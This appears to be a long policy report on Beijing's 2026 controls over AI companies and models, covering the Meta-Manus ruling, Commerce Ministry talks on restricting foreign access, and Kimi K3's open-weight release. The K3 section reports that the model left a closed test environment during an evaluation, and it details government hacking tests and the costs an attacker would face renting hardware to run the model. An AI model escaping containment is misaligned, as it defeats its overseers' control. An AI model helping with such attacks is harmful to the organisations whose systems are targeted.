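The NDRC acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains how they work in *The Meta-Manus deal*. A foreign investor must file for review before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly lead the reviews. They can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, they can order the parties to sell shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it.

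Zhou believes this was the first publicly reported use of the Measures to prohibit a foreign takeover in AI. Zhou also thinks officials were worried about the transfer of algorithms developed in China. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reported in July that investigators were still looking into possible export-control violations. But the order relied on investment law, so the NDRC didn't have to show that Manus's software was on the export catalogue.

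Beijing needed a reason to treat the purchase of a Singapore company as an investment in China, but the one-sentence notice didn't give one. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) suggests two possibilities. Officials could argue that the original company still had enough of a presence in China, or that the technology should never have left. The second argument is much broader, because it could apply to any startup that built its product in China and moved later. Zhou also describes a broad approach, saying that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from and give less weight to where its parent company is registered.

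### What moving to Singapore achieved

Chinese officials and investors call this kind of move "Singapore-washing". It partly worked for Manus, which raised American money and found customers outside China. The Financial Times expected its subscriptions to bring in more than $300 million a year after the separation. In June, the Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August the plan was to stay in Singapore and operate independently of Tencent.

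Moving abroad did not free Manus's owners to sell to an American company. Trivium had doubted that Beijing could enforce an order when both Meta and Manus were abroad. But the founders were in Beijing and could not leave, and several of the earlier investors had businesses in China to protect. The pressure on these people probably mattered more than the legal theory. Chinese officials can still put pressure on a founder who moves abroad but keeps family, colleagues or investors in China.

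Beijing has since made the legal position clearer. The interim registration rule of October 2026 also covers deals that put a Chinese owner of listed technology under foreign control.

### New limits on investment and travel

On 1 June 2026 the State Council published a Regulation on Outbound Investment, which took effect a month later. Reuters linked it to Manus, but *China tightens oversight of outbound investment with new regulation* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the State Council had approved the text on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC's order. Drafting had taken more than a year, so the Manus case can't have prompted the regulation. The case may have influenced the final version, since officials were already reviewing the deal in January.

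The regulation closes several routes a startup might use to leave China. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, investors can't get around the export catalogue by posting engineers abroad, training foreign staff or giving technical advice remotely. The government can also review overseas investments, and sales of overseas assets, that may affect national security. A founder who lives in China counts as an investor, and Mondaq's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that even a foreign founder may be covered if running the business requires time in China. The regulation leaves the review thresholds and procedures to later rules.

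Han Shen Lin of the consultancy The Asia Group told Reuters that the regulation mainly aims to stop Chinese firms from selling strategic assets to foreigners, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The regulation doesn't extend the catalogue, and the ban on moving technology through staff postings applies only to listed technologies.

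In April the NDRC also said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely, with American investors as the main concern, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, need government approval before they accept American capital. The article relies on another outlet for this and cites no published order, so the list of companies is less certain than the general tightening.

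Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need approval to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. In September it reported that the rule now also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed people, who couldn't say how many employees the limits affect and said the limits were not necessarily a response to Manus. Under separate, public rules in force since 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving whom they judge to endanger China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

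### From selling a company to giving away a model

In both cases Beijing prevented an American company from owning a technology developed in China. It did not stop a Chinese company from giving its technology away, and in 2026 it treated American ownership and free release very differently. DeepSeek and Alibaba continued to publish model weights while officials were limiting travel by their staff. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a few months after the reported limits on its American funding. An American company could download K3 for free but might have needed Beijing's permission to buy a small stake in Moonshot.

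This makes sense if Beijing cares most about who will build the next model. Published weights give outsiders one finished product, while the developer keeps its staff, training methods and future profits. A buyer of the company gets all of these, and an engineer who emigrates takes some of them along. By this reasoning, Beijing would allow publication only as long as officials consider the finished product safe to share. The TikTok and Manus cases didn't turn on what a stranger might do with a copy, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to a model that is unusually good at hacking.

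The older export procedure also fits a sale much better than a free download. To get a licence for restricted technology, a company has to submit a signed contract and proof of both parties' legal status. A company that posts weights on a public site has no particular foreign partner and usually no signed contract. The regulations cover "other" forms of technology transfer, so the ministry could argue that a public upload is an export, but it would have to adapt the procedure before it could license an upload.

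Timing would matter even more with published weights, because Beijing could not reverse their release. The NDRC could undo the Manus purchase four months after Meta announced it because Meta could return the company and earlier investors could take it back. With weights, Beijing would have to act before the release, as it did before the TikTok transfer, and would need to know that the release was coming.

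The two cases are also a small sample, and both involved an American buyer when relations between the two governments were tense. They don't show whether Beijing would have blocked a Brazilian or Emirati buyer, let alone a release open to everyone. But officials have shown that they are willing to change the export catalogue in the middle of negotiations, reverse a finished deal without publishing their reasons, and put pressure on founders personally. They can apply that pressure without using the catalogue, and most of the people who decide whether to publish a leading Chinese model live in China.

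## The Commerce Ministry's meetings with AI companies in summer 2026

The TikTok and Manus cases were about the sale of companies and their technology. In June 2026, some weeks after the NDRC ordered Meta to give up Manus, Chinese officials began discussing with AI developers whether people abroad should keep access to the country's best models. The Commerce Ministry led the talks and did not respond to Reuters' questions about them. Public knowledge of the talks comes from three news reports that rely on unnamed sources.

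### What Reuters reported

Reuters first reported the meetings on 7 July, in a story carried in full by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Three people familiar with the talks said officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and NDRC officials also attended.

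Two of the three sources said that the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Two said that the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models. Only one said that officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law, and only that person mentioned a possible restriction on who may fund AI startups. Reuters couldn't find out how the limits on access would work or whether they would take effect.

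The idea about leaks probably doesn't threaten open publication, because a company that posts the weights of its own model isn't leaking or stealing them. The offence would mostly apply to engineers who take a closed model's weights or training methods to a competitor. It would affect publication only if somebody published a model that another rule had already forbidden the company to publish.

Reuters didn't name DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the startups best known for publishing weights, but its list was incomplete and they may have attended. The three companies it named have both open and closed models, so limits on foreign API customers would concern them as much as limits on downloads.

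### The Wall Street Journal and Financial Times reports

Raffaele Huang and Tina Li of the Wall Street Journal later reported that, according to their sources, officials were considering a stricter review of models before their release. If the review found sensitive technology in a model, officials could make the developer postpone its public release or withhold it from certain users, such as foreign entities. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage.

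This review would differ from the approval the CAC already requires, which mainly tests what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. Reviewers looking for sensitive technology would have to examine what a model can do and how its developer built it, so a model could fail even if its answers were acceptable.

A rule against foreign users would effectively ban developers from publishing open-weight models, although they could still share the weights privately with approved companies in China.

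The Financial Times published its own report on 21 July, citing two people. According to The Standard's summary, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies on how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading startups. Capacity's summary, *China considers export controls on AI*, adds that the ministry had reportedly spoken with Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights and the transfer of training data abroad.

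The three reports agree on the main facts, but they may not be independent, since the same people could have talked to more than one newspaper. The ministry's proposal in October to put frontier models on the export catalogue makes it much more likely that the talks went roughly as the reports describe. The proposal doesn't confirm every idea from July, and the claim about the national security offence still comes from only one person.

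Some retellings made the plans sound more advanced than they were. A July brief from FDD attributes to the ministry a scheme of simple licences for weaker models and extensive monitoring for stronger ones. Reuters had reported a similar idea from a panel of legal experts, but only as a hint of what the ministry might do. FDD also says the proposed penalties target distillation, whereas Reuters' source spoke of leaks and theft.

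### Fear of Mythos

Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Webster recounts that Anthropic had used it to discover old flaws in widely used programs, including the operating system OpenBSD, and then gave access only to organisations it trusted so they could repair their systems. Chinese officials feared that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, a major supplier to the Chinese government, said publicly that China needed its own equivalent of Mythos.

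Chinese companies had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starting on 10 July. According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, a developer had found code in the tool that was designed to detect users who were in China or had links to Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it.

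Mythos probably gave Beijing a reason to restrict Chinese models by showing officials what one might soon be able to do. If a Chinese company published a model with the same skills, criminals and hostile groups that have no access to Mythos could use it against Chinese systems. Huang and Li's sources described a similar concern, that technology China shares could help adversaries or other malicious actors, who might turn it against China. Fear of Mythos doesn't by itself explain why Beijing would restrict Chinese models, because keeping Qwen or GLM from foreigners would not stop the US government from using Mythos.

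Huang and Li report another motive, protecting technical secrets. Open releases and research papers can expose them, and Western laboratories have already adopted some Chinese methods for using computing power more efficiently. Officials had been asking companies and researchers where China has a technological edge.

These motives would lead to different rules. A government worried about attacks would test each model's hacking skills and could allow the release of a harmless model with an ingenious design. If it were worried about trade secrets, it might block the same model to protect that design, and it would also have to control research papers. The reports don't establish which concern mattered more to the ministry.

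### The American restriction of June 2026

During the Chinese talks, Washington restricted two American models. On 2 June the Trump administration issued an executive order asking American companies to submit new models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of Mythos, without submitting it, according to FDD.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls would apply to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, according to News Times' *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* (2026). Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic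 couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government partly lifted the ban after two weeks and cancelled the controls after three. By early July Fable was available again with new safeguards, but Mythos was still open only to some trusted American organisations.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets the ministry's meetings as a response to these events, with Beijing wanting a similar power after seeing Washington control who could use a dangerous tool. Huang and Li's reporting supports this, describing Chinese regulators as more convinced after the American episode that governments must tightly control technology that could be used to wage cyberwarfare or develop biological weapons. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The News International that China would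 have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous.

However, the American case is a poor guide to open weights. Anthropic ran both models as a service, so Washington could impose a drastic order, see what happened and reverse it within the month. Beijing could not test an order this way on a model whose weights had already been published.

In January 2025 the US government announced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted models whose weights were already public. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, as Cheung and Wang describe.

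Beijing also has more to lose abroad than Washington did, because free access is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. On the American startup Vercel's platform, DeepSeek's share of AI usage rose from 1% in April to 23% in June, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. These users bring China more influence than money, and people in the industry told Huang and Li that tighter controls could drive them away.

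The curbs could also undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a tool for development in poorer countries, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of a new Chinese-led organisation meant to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. The NDRC, whose officials attended the Commerce Ministry's meetings, was promoting the same effort through its July action plan.

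### Chen Bing's three tiers

Reuters couldn't learn how a Chinese restriction might work, so it pointed to a roundtable on open-source AI that the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court had convened in May. An official journal of the court published a summary. Reuters briefly attributes the idea of a tiered system to the participants in general, while Cheung and Wang's fuller account attributes it to one participant, Chen Bing of Nankai University.

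Under Chen's tiers, basic technology would require a filing, and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Publishing technology that bears on national security would be banned in principle, though Chen allowed for limited release within a strictly controlled scope. Cheung and Wang call this general approach "tiered governance".

The difficulty is deciding which tier a model belongs in. A model that is very good at hacking is both frontier technology and a matter of national security. Its developer can try to pass the assessment if officials put it in the middle tier, but has almost no chance of publishing it if they put it in the top tier.

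The discussion at the roundtable went beyond calls for restrictions. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall or trace published weights, but also described them as digital infrastructure with implications for China's sovereignty.

The court's involvement gives the proposal some prestige but no legal force. The court's first general guidance on AI disputes, issued in September, dealt with liability after harm has occurred. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* summarises the guidance's 24 articles on how lower courts should apply existing laws, and lists no tiers for publication.

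In official guidance issued four months after the roundtable, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider how open and closed models differ, including in how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them. Judges may also reduce the liability of people who provide open-source code for free and have disclosed what it does and its security risks. The guidance does not settle whether developers may publish their models.

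### Huang Li, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan

Huang Li's "negative list" would go further than Chen's tiers by barring outright any model whose weights could help with biological or chemical weapons or reveal vulnerabilities in computer systems. The proposal appeared in 2026 in a Chinese journal on science and technology management, with support from a major project of the National Social Science Fund. The state funding suggests official interest in the subject but doesn't mean that any ministry accepts the proposal.

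The rule on vulnerabilities would also be hard to apply as it stands. Any good programming model can find some security holes, so applying the rule literally would stop publication of nearly every leading Chinese model. Regulators would need a threshold, such as the ability to find serious flaws that human experts have missed.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has argued for regulation by tier and class since at least 2024. Zhou led the group of academy researchers that wrote the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, a nonbinding proposal. Neither the legislature nor the State Council requested it, and its full title describes it as an expert draft for suggestions.

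Zhang Linghan directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law. Cheung and Wang also count her among the supporters of tiers, citing a 2025 article about responsible innovation in open-source AI. She and Zhou Hui contributed, with Yang Jianjun and others, to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a forum in a Chinese social science journal. Its editors wrote that scholars were producing one draft AI law after another. They said most of the field wanted faster legislation, but the field still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

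People who support tiers can also be enthusiastic about open weights. One example is Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang list alongside Zhou and Zhang Linghan. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, argues that publication offsets American limits on computing power and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to Chinese models. Zhang Huibin also expects countries that adopt these models to accept Chinese technical standards. Someone with these views can support tiers as a way to keep most models open.

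### A state broadcaster takes up the idea

The idea reached a wider public on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account from the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long defence of Chinese open models. The piece began with an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face that month. The platform's security team had struggled to analyse the attack with commercial models, so it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished within hours. The commentary accused Western critics of using safety as a pretext for excluding Chinese technology.

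Only later did it turn to limits, which it credited to unnamed people who study AI policy. Their version was milder than Chen's.

| Type of technology | Chen Bing, May | Yuyuan Tantian, July |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Publication after a filing | Open release |
| Frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Limited release of some abilities |
| Most sensitive | In principle no publication, or only within a strictly controlled scope | Access controls and safety tests |

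The people quoted in the commentary also wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. For after release, they wanted procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and dealing with modified versions of a model. They didn't propose export controls or separate rules for foreigners.

The commentary was partly aimed at Washington, which was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. It presented tiered governance as the sensible alternative to indiscriminate blocking, and said governments should judge a model by its abilities and risks rather than its country of origin. CCTV could make this case to Americans without announcing anything about Chinese law. About a week earlier, the same account had reported from the Shanghai conference in an article that HK01 reprinted as *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026). Its writer had spoken with people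 from the NDRC there, but the article praised openness and didn't mention tiers.

### Whether Beijing had made up its mind

Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing "is converging on" tiered governance. One reason to believe them is that legal scholars, a state broadcaster and the Commerce Ministry all discussed possible limits on the most advanced models within about three months. But Cheung and Wang are more cautious in the body of their article, where they say tiers are still only under discussion among scholars and in party media.

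The link between the scholars and the ministry is also weak. None of the three news reports mentions an official proposing Chen's tiers. Reuters took the tiers from the roundtable, as did Cheung and Wang. The closest match is the review described in Huang and Li's report, which could end in a delay or restricted access, much like the assessment in Chen's middle tier.

Webster, writing four days later, thought Beijing was still undecided. He added that officials who became more worried about AI might still not ban open releases. They could require developers to keep dangerous information out of a model's training data, or to train the model to refuse certain requests, before releasing it. He also pointed out that observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, but releases had continued.

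Webster accepts that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases without closing all models, which would look much like a tiered system. He disagrees with Cheung and Wang mainly about whether Beijing had already chosen that course. Webster had the better case on the evidence available in August, because no official had publicly proposed a tier or said what would put a model in it.

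The October draft moved policy towards Cheung and Wang's view by singling out advanced models for export licences, but its simplified treatment of open-source releases left much of Webster's question unanswered. Officials had faced a practical choice well before October. Nine days after Reuters reported the meetings, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights.

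## Kimi K3: why Beijing allowed a frontier model to be published

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the Commerce Ministry had already met Chinese companies to discuss limits on such models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote the next day that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish a model this capable, as Cheung and Wang recount. Chinese officials haven't publicly explained the decision. Two reasons best fit the evidence. Openness was bringing China users, technical help and goodwill, and K3 was still far behind the best American models at hacking. Some people in the industry also argue that few attackers could run such a large model, but this argument is weaker than it sounds.

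### K3 and its American rivals

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 (Fortune, 2026). Most of K3's parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only about 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, so K3 needs much less computing power than its full size suggests.

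Moonshot acknowledged that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked K3 behind both, in third place on its combined index with 57 points, about level with the older GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 did better at front-end coding, which produces the visible part of a website or app. In blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred its work to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 is the first Chinese model to top that ranking, according to The Wire China.

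Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, posted with the weights, gives scores on several dozen tests. The gap varies a good deal from test to test.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Expert questions in many fields, without tools (HLE) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Research physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
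| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Long software projects (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

K3's lead on long software projects is uncertain. Moonshot notes that Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under a licence that Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out is stricter than those on earlier Kimi models. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause doesn't affect companies that only run the model for their own work.

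### The British and American hacking tests

While K3 was still available only as a hosted service, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well it could attack computer systems. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The institutes compared K3 with American models, turning off those models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on.

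ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a security hole it has been told about into a working attack. It uses 41 recent holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage, from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory and finally making it run code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never reached the final stage, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

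In the other test, each model had to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access to the network and instructs it to attack. Real networks are harder, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a path to the goal.

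K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. Others can strip the safeguards from the published weights, but this finding means a customer of Moonshot's own service could get the same help without altering anything.

These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wide margin of error, but the gap on the hardest stage is too large to be measurement error. An official in Beijing who read the assessment before 27 July would have learned that K3 was the most dangerous open model yet but was still clearly weaker than models the United States already had. That reassurance was unlikely to last, because open models had been catching up with closed ones in hacking during 2026, according to an earlier UK AISI analysis described in *Import AI 465* (Clark,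 2026). In August the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that K3 had also left a closed test environment during a separate evaluation.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot's announcement. The Stanford University project DigiChina, which collected specialists' comments in its *Forum*, calls the release's timing "seemingly coordinated". The dates suggest coordination but don't prove it, since any Chinese company with a new model would want to show it that week.

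In the official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged all countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The sentence comes between a description of AI as an engine of world growth and a call to modernise industry, so Xi presented openness as a means to economic development. He did not mention model weights or what Chinese companies may publish.

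Later he listed what China would give developing countries over the next five years: 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The list does not include AI models, so Beijing could keep every promise in the speech and still stop a company from publishing its next model.

Xi was more specific about control, asking for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". For published weights, the most important control would be a legal check before release. Xi also told governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint usually aimed at Washington. Beijing would find it awkward to cite national security soon afterwards as a reason to keep Chinese models from foreigners.

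Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, writes in the DigiChina collection that Xi's closing request for measures against "loss of control" was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the term. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a change of priorities in the speech. She writes that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks on AI, and that they treated the dangers of powerful models as remote while China's own models lagged.

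Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Xi's speech showed that China wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Both K3's release and a later restriction would fit her reading of the speech.

Other officials treated K3 as an achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government celebrated the release two days after the launch in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). State media joined in. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quoted Chinese analysts who linked such models to the country's "inclusive" approach to AI. A city government doesn't decide national security policy, but it would be unlikely to advertise a release that the ministries were trying to stop.

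### Users and outside help

Chinese open models were downloaded more than American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, who also report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. In October, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on use in the United States, where the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the company had halved its AI costs by switching to Kimi and GLM, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes concern in Washington about this growth, which has led some Americans to call for bans.

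Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap. Luong shows that in January 2026 Moonshot's earlier model K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Download counts overstate how much the models are used, because many people download a model once to try it. The more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen are better evidence of use, since someone had to do some work to make each one, but the count doesn't show how many of them anyone relies on.

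Publishing a model's weights also lets Chinese developers rely on other companies' computers to serve it. On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached its capacity. By 27 July, seven outside companies were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* makes the general point that publication can spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own machines. NVIDIA has also helped by publishing its own version of K3 in a number format made for its hardware.

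This is worth a lot to companies with so few chips. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025. Luong cites one estimate of less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies and another that puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. Moonshot also earns money from the attention. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites a report that its API revenue tripled after K3 came out. But outsiders who run K3 don't give Moonshot the computing power to train its successor. Schaefer expects the rising cost of training to tempt Chinese companies to close their models, whatever the government decides.

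### Work for Chinese chipmakers

Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips, partly because developers have spent years writing for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. To compete, Chinese chipmakers need important models to run well on their own chips. When DeepSeek published V4 in the spring, eight of them had it working the same day, according to Sharma. In 2025, DeepSeek had adopted a data format that it said was designed for the next generation of domestic chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. He also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that factories couldn't make enough of them.

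Sharma doesn't think this has locked anyone in, because engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips within days. K3 itself fits the pattern poorly, since the main published instructions for running it recommended Nvidia's newest servers. Beijing could also get much of this benefit without open publication, because a developer can share its weights privately with Huawei before a launch. A ban would probably reduce this benefit less than any other benefit of openness.

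### Trust and influence abroad

Many foreign customers, by contrast, won't use a closed Chinese service at all. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". Published weights spare these customers the worries about data and sudden cut-offs that Chinese users have about foreign services. By the time K3 arrived, closed American models had lost some of their reputation for reliability. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted that the release came a month after the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos withdrawn.

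In developing countries, openness may also bring political influence. Sharma compares Chinese models to the telephone networks that Huawei and its state-controlled rival ZTE built abroad with cheap state credit. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion for a national network without requiring it to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it divided the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Sharma expects open weights to play the role that subsidised equipment did then. The model is free, and the chips, cloud services and training courses around it come from Chinese companies. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

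Sharma accepts that the comparison has a weakness, because a government can keep a downloaded model forever and replace it far more cheaply than a phone network. Developers in Southeast Asia have built their main regional models on both American and Chinese ones to avoid depending on either country. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

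Sharma answers that these countries will come to depend on the next release, not on the file they already have. If that's right, Beijing gains some power from being able to withhold future models, but only as long as governments expect it not to. A ban would give them a reason to switch while switching is still easy. This makes the diplomatic benefit the strongest argument for continuing to publish, and the hardest to measure. Webster adds that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China.

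### Whether K3's size keeps attackers out

The Zhipu engineer who spoke to Cheung and Wang thought that too few people could run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The arithmetic seems to support this. Moonshot stores K3's weights mainly as 4-bit numbers, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The accelerators that run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory. K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, so it needs at least 18 of them, plus memory for the text it is processing. Keeping the unused experts on a disk would make K3 very slow, because it may need different ones for the next token. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, puts the hardware cost at $740,000.

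An attacker can rent the hardware instead of buying it. The cloud company Hyperstack rented out machines for running K3, and its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a trial run. The downloaded file was 1.56 terabytes. The engineers used 32 H100s because the software has to split the model evenly and 16 would have been too few. On 28 July, one day after publication, K3 was answering questions eleven minutes after they started the program. The price was $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day, for spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at any time.

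The set-up's limits support part of the engineer's argument. It could hold about 140,000 tokens of text in working memory, enough for only one or two long attacks at once. Running hundreds of copies of K3 in parallel would take many such clusters, and a cloud company might notice. But a criminal group that wants to break into one hospital or supplier doesn't need that many copies.

Buying access by the token is cheaper still. Most of the outside companies that offered K3 on the day of publication charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. UK AISI and CAISI allowed each attempt on their simulated network up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $1,500 even if every token were charged at the output price. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so a success would cost about $15,000 at most. But a company that sells access can watch for attacks and cut off the customer,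 which is harder when the attacker rents whole machines.

Developers can also make smaller models from a large one. DeepSeek trained several models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on the outputs of R1. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest would take up 35 gigabytes and fit on a single accelerator. A small copy of K3 would lose some of K3's ability, probably most in long attacks where one mistake can ruin the rest. It would still be useful for shorter jobs, such as looking for a known type of flaw in a program.

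New hardware is also making K3 easier to run. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators can run the whole model, and Dell already sells a suitable machine. It is still far too expensive for a lone hobbyist, but a company, a university or a small state can afford one.

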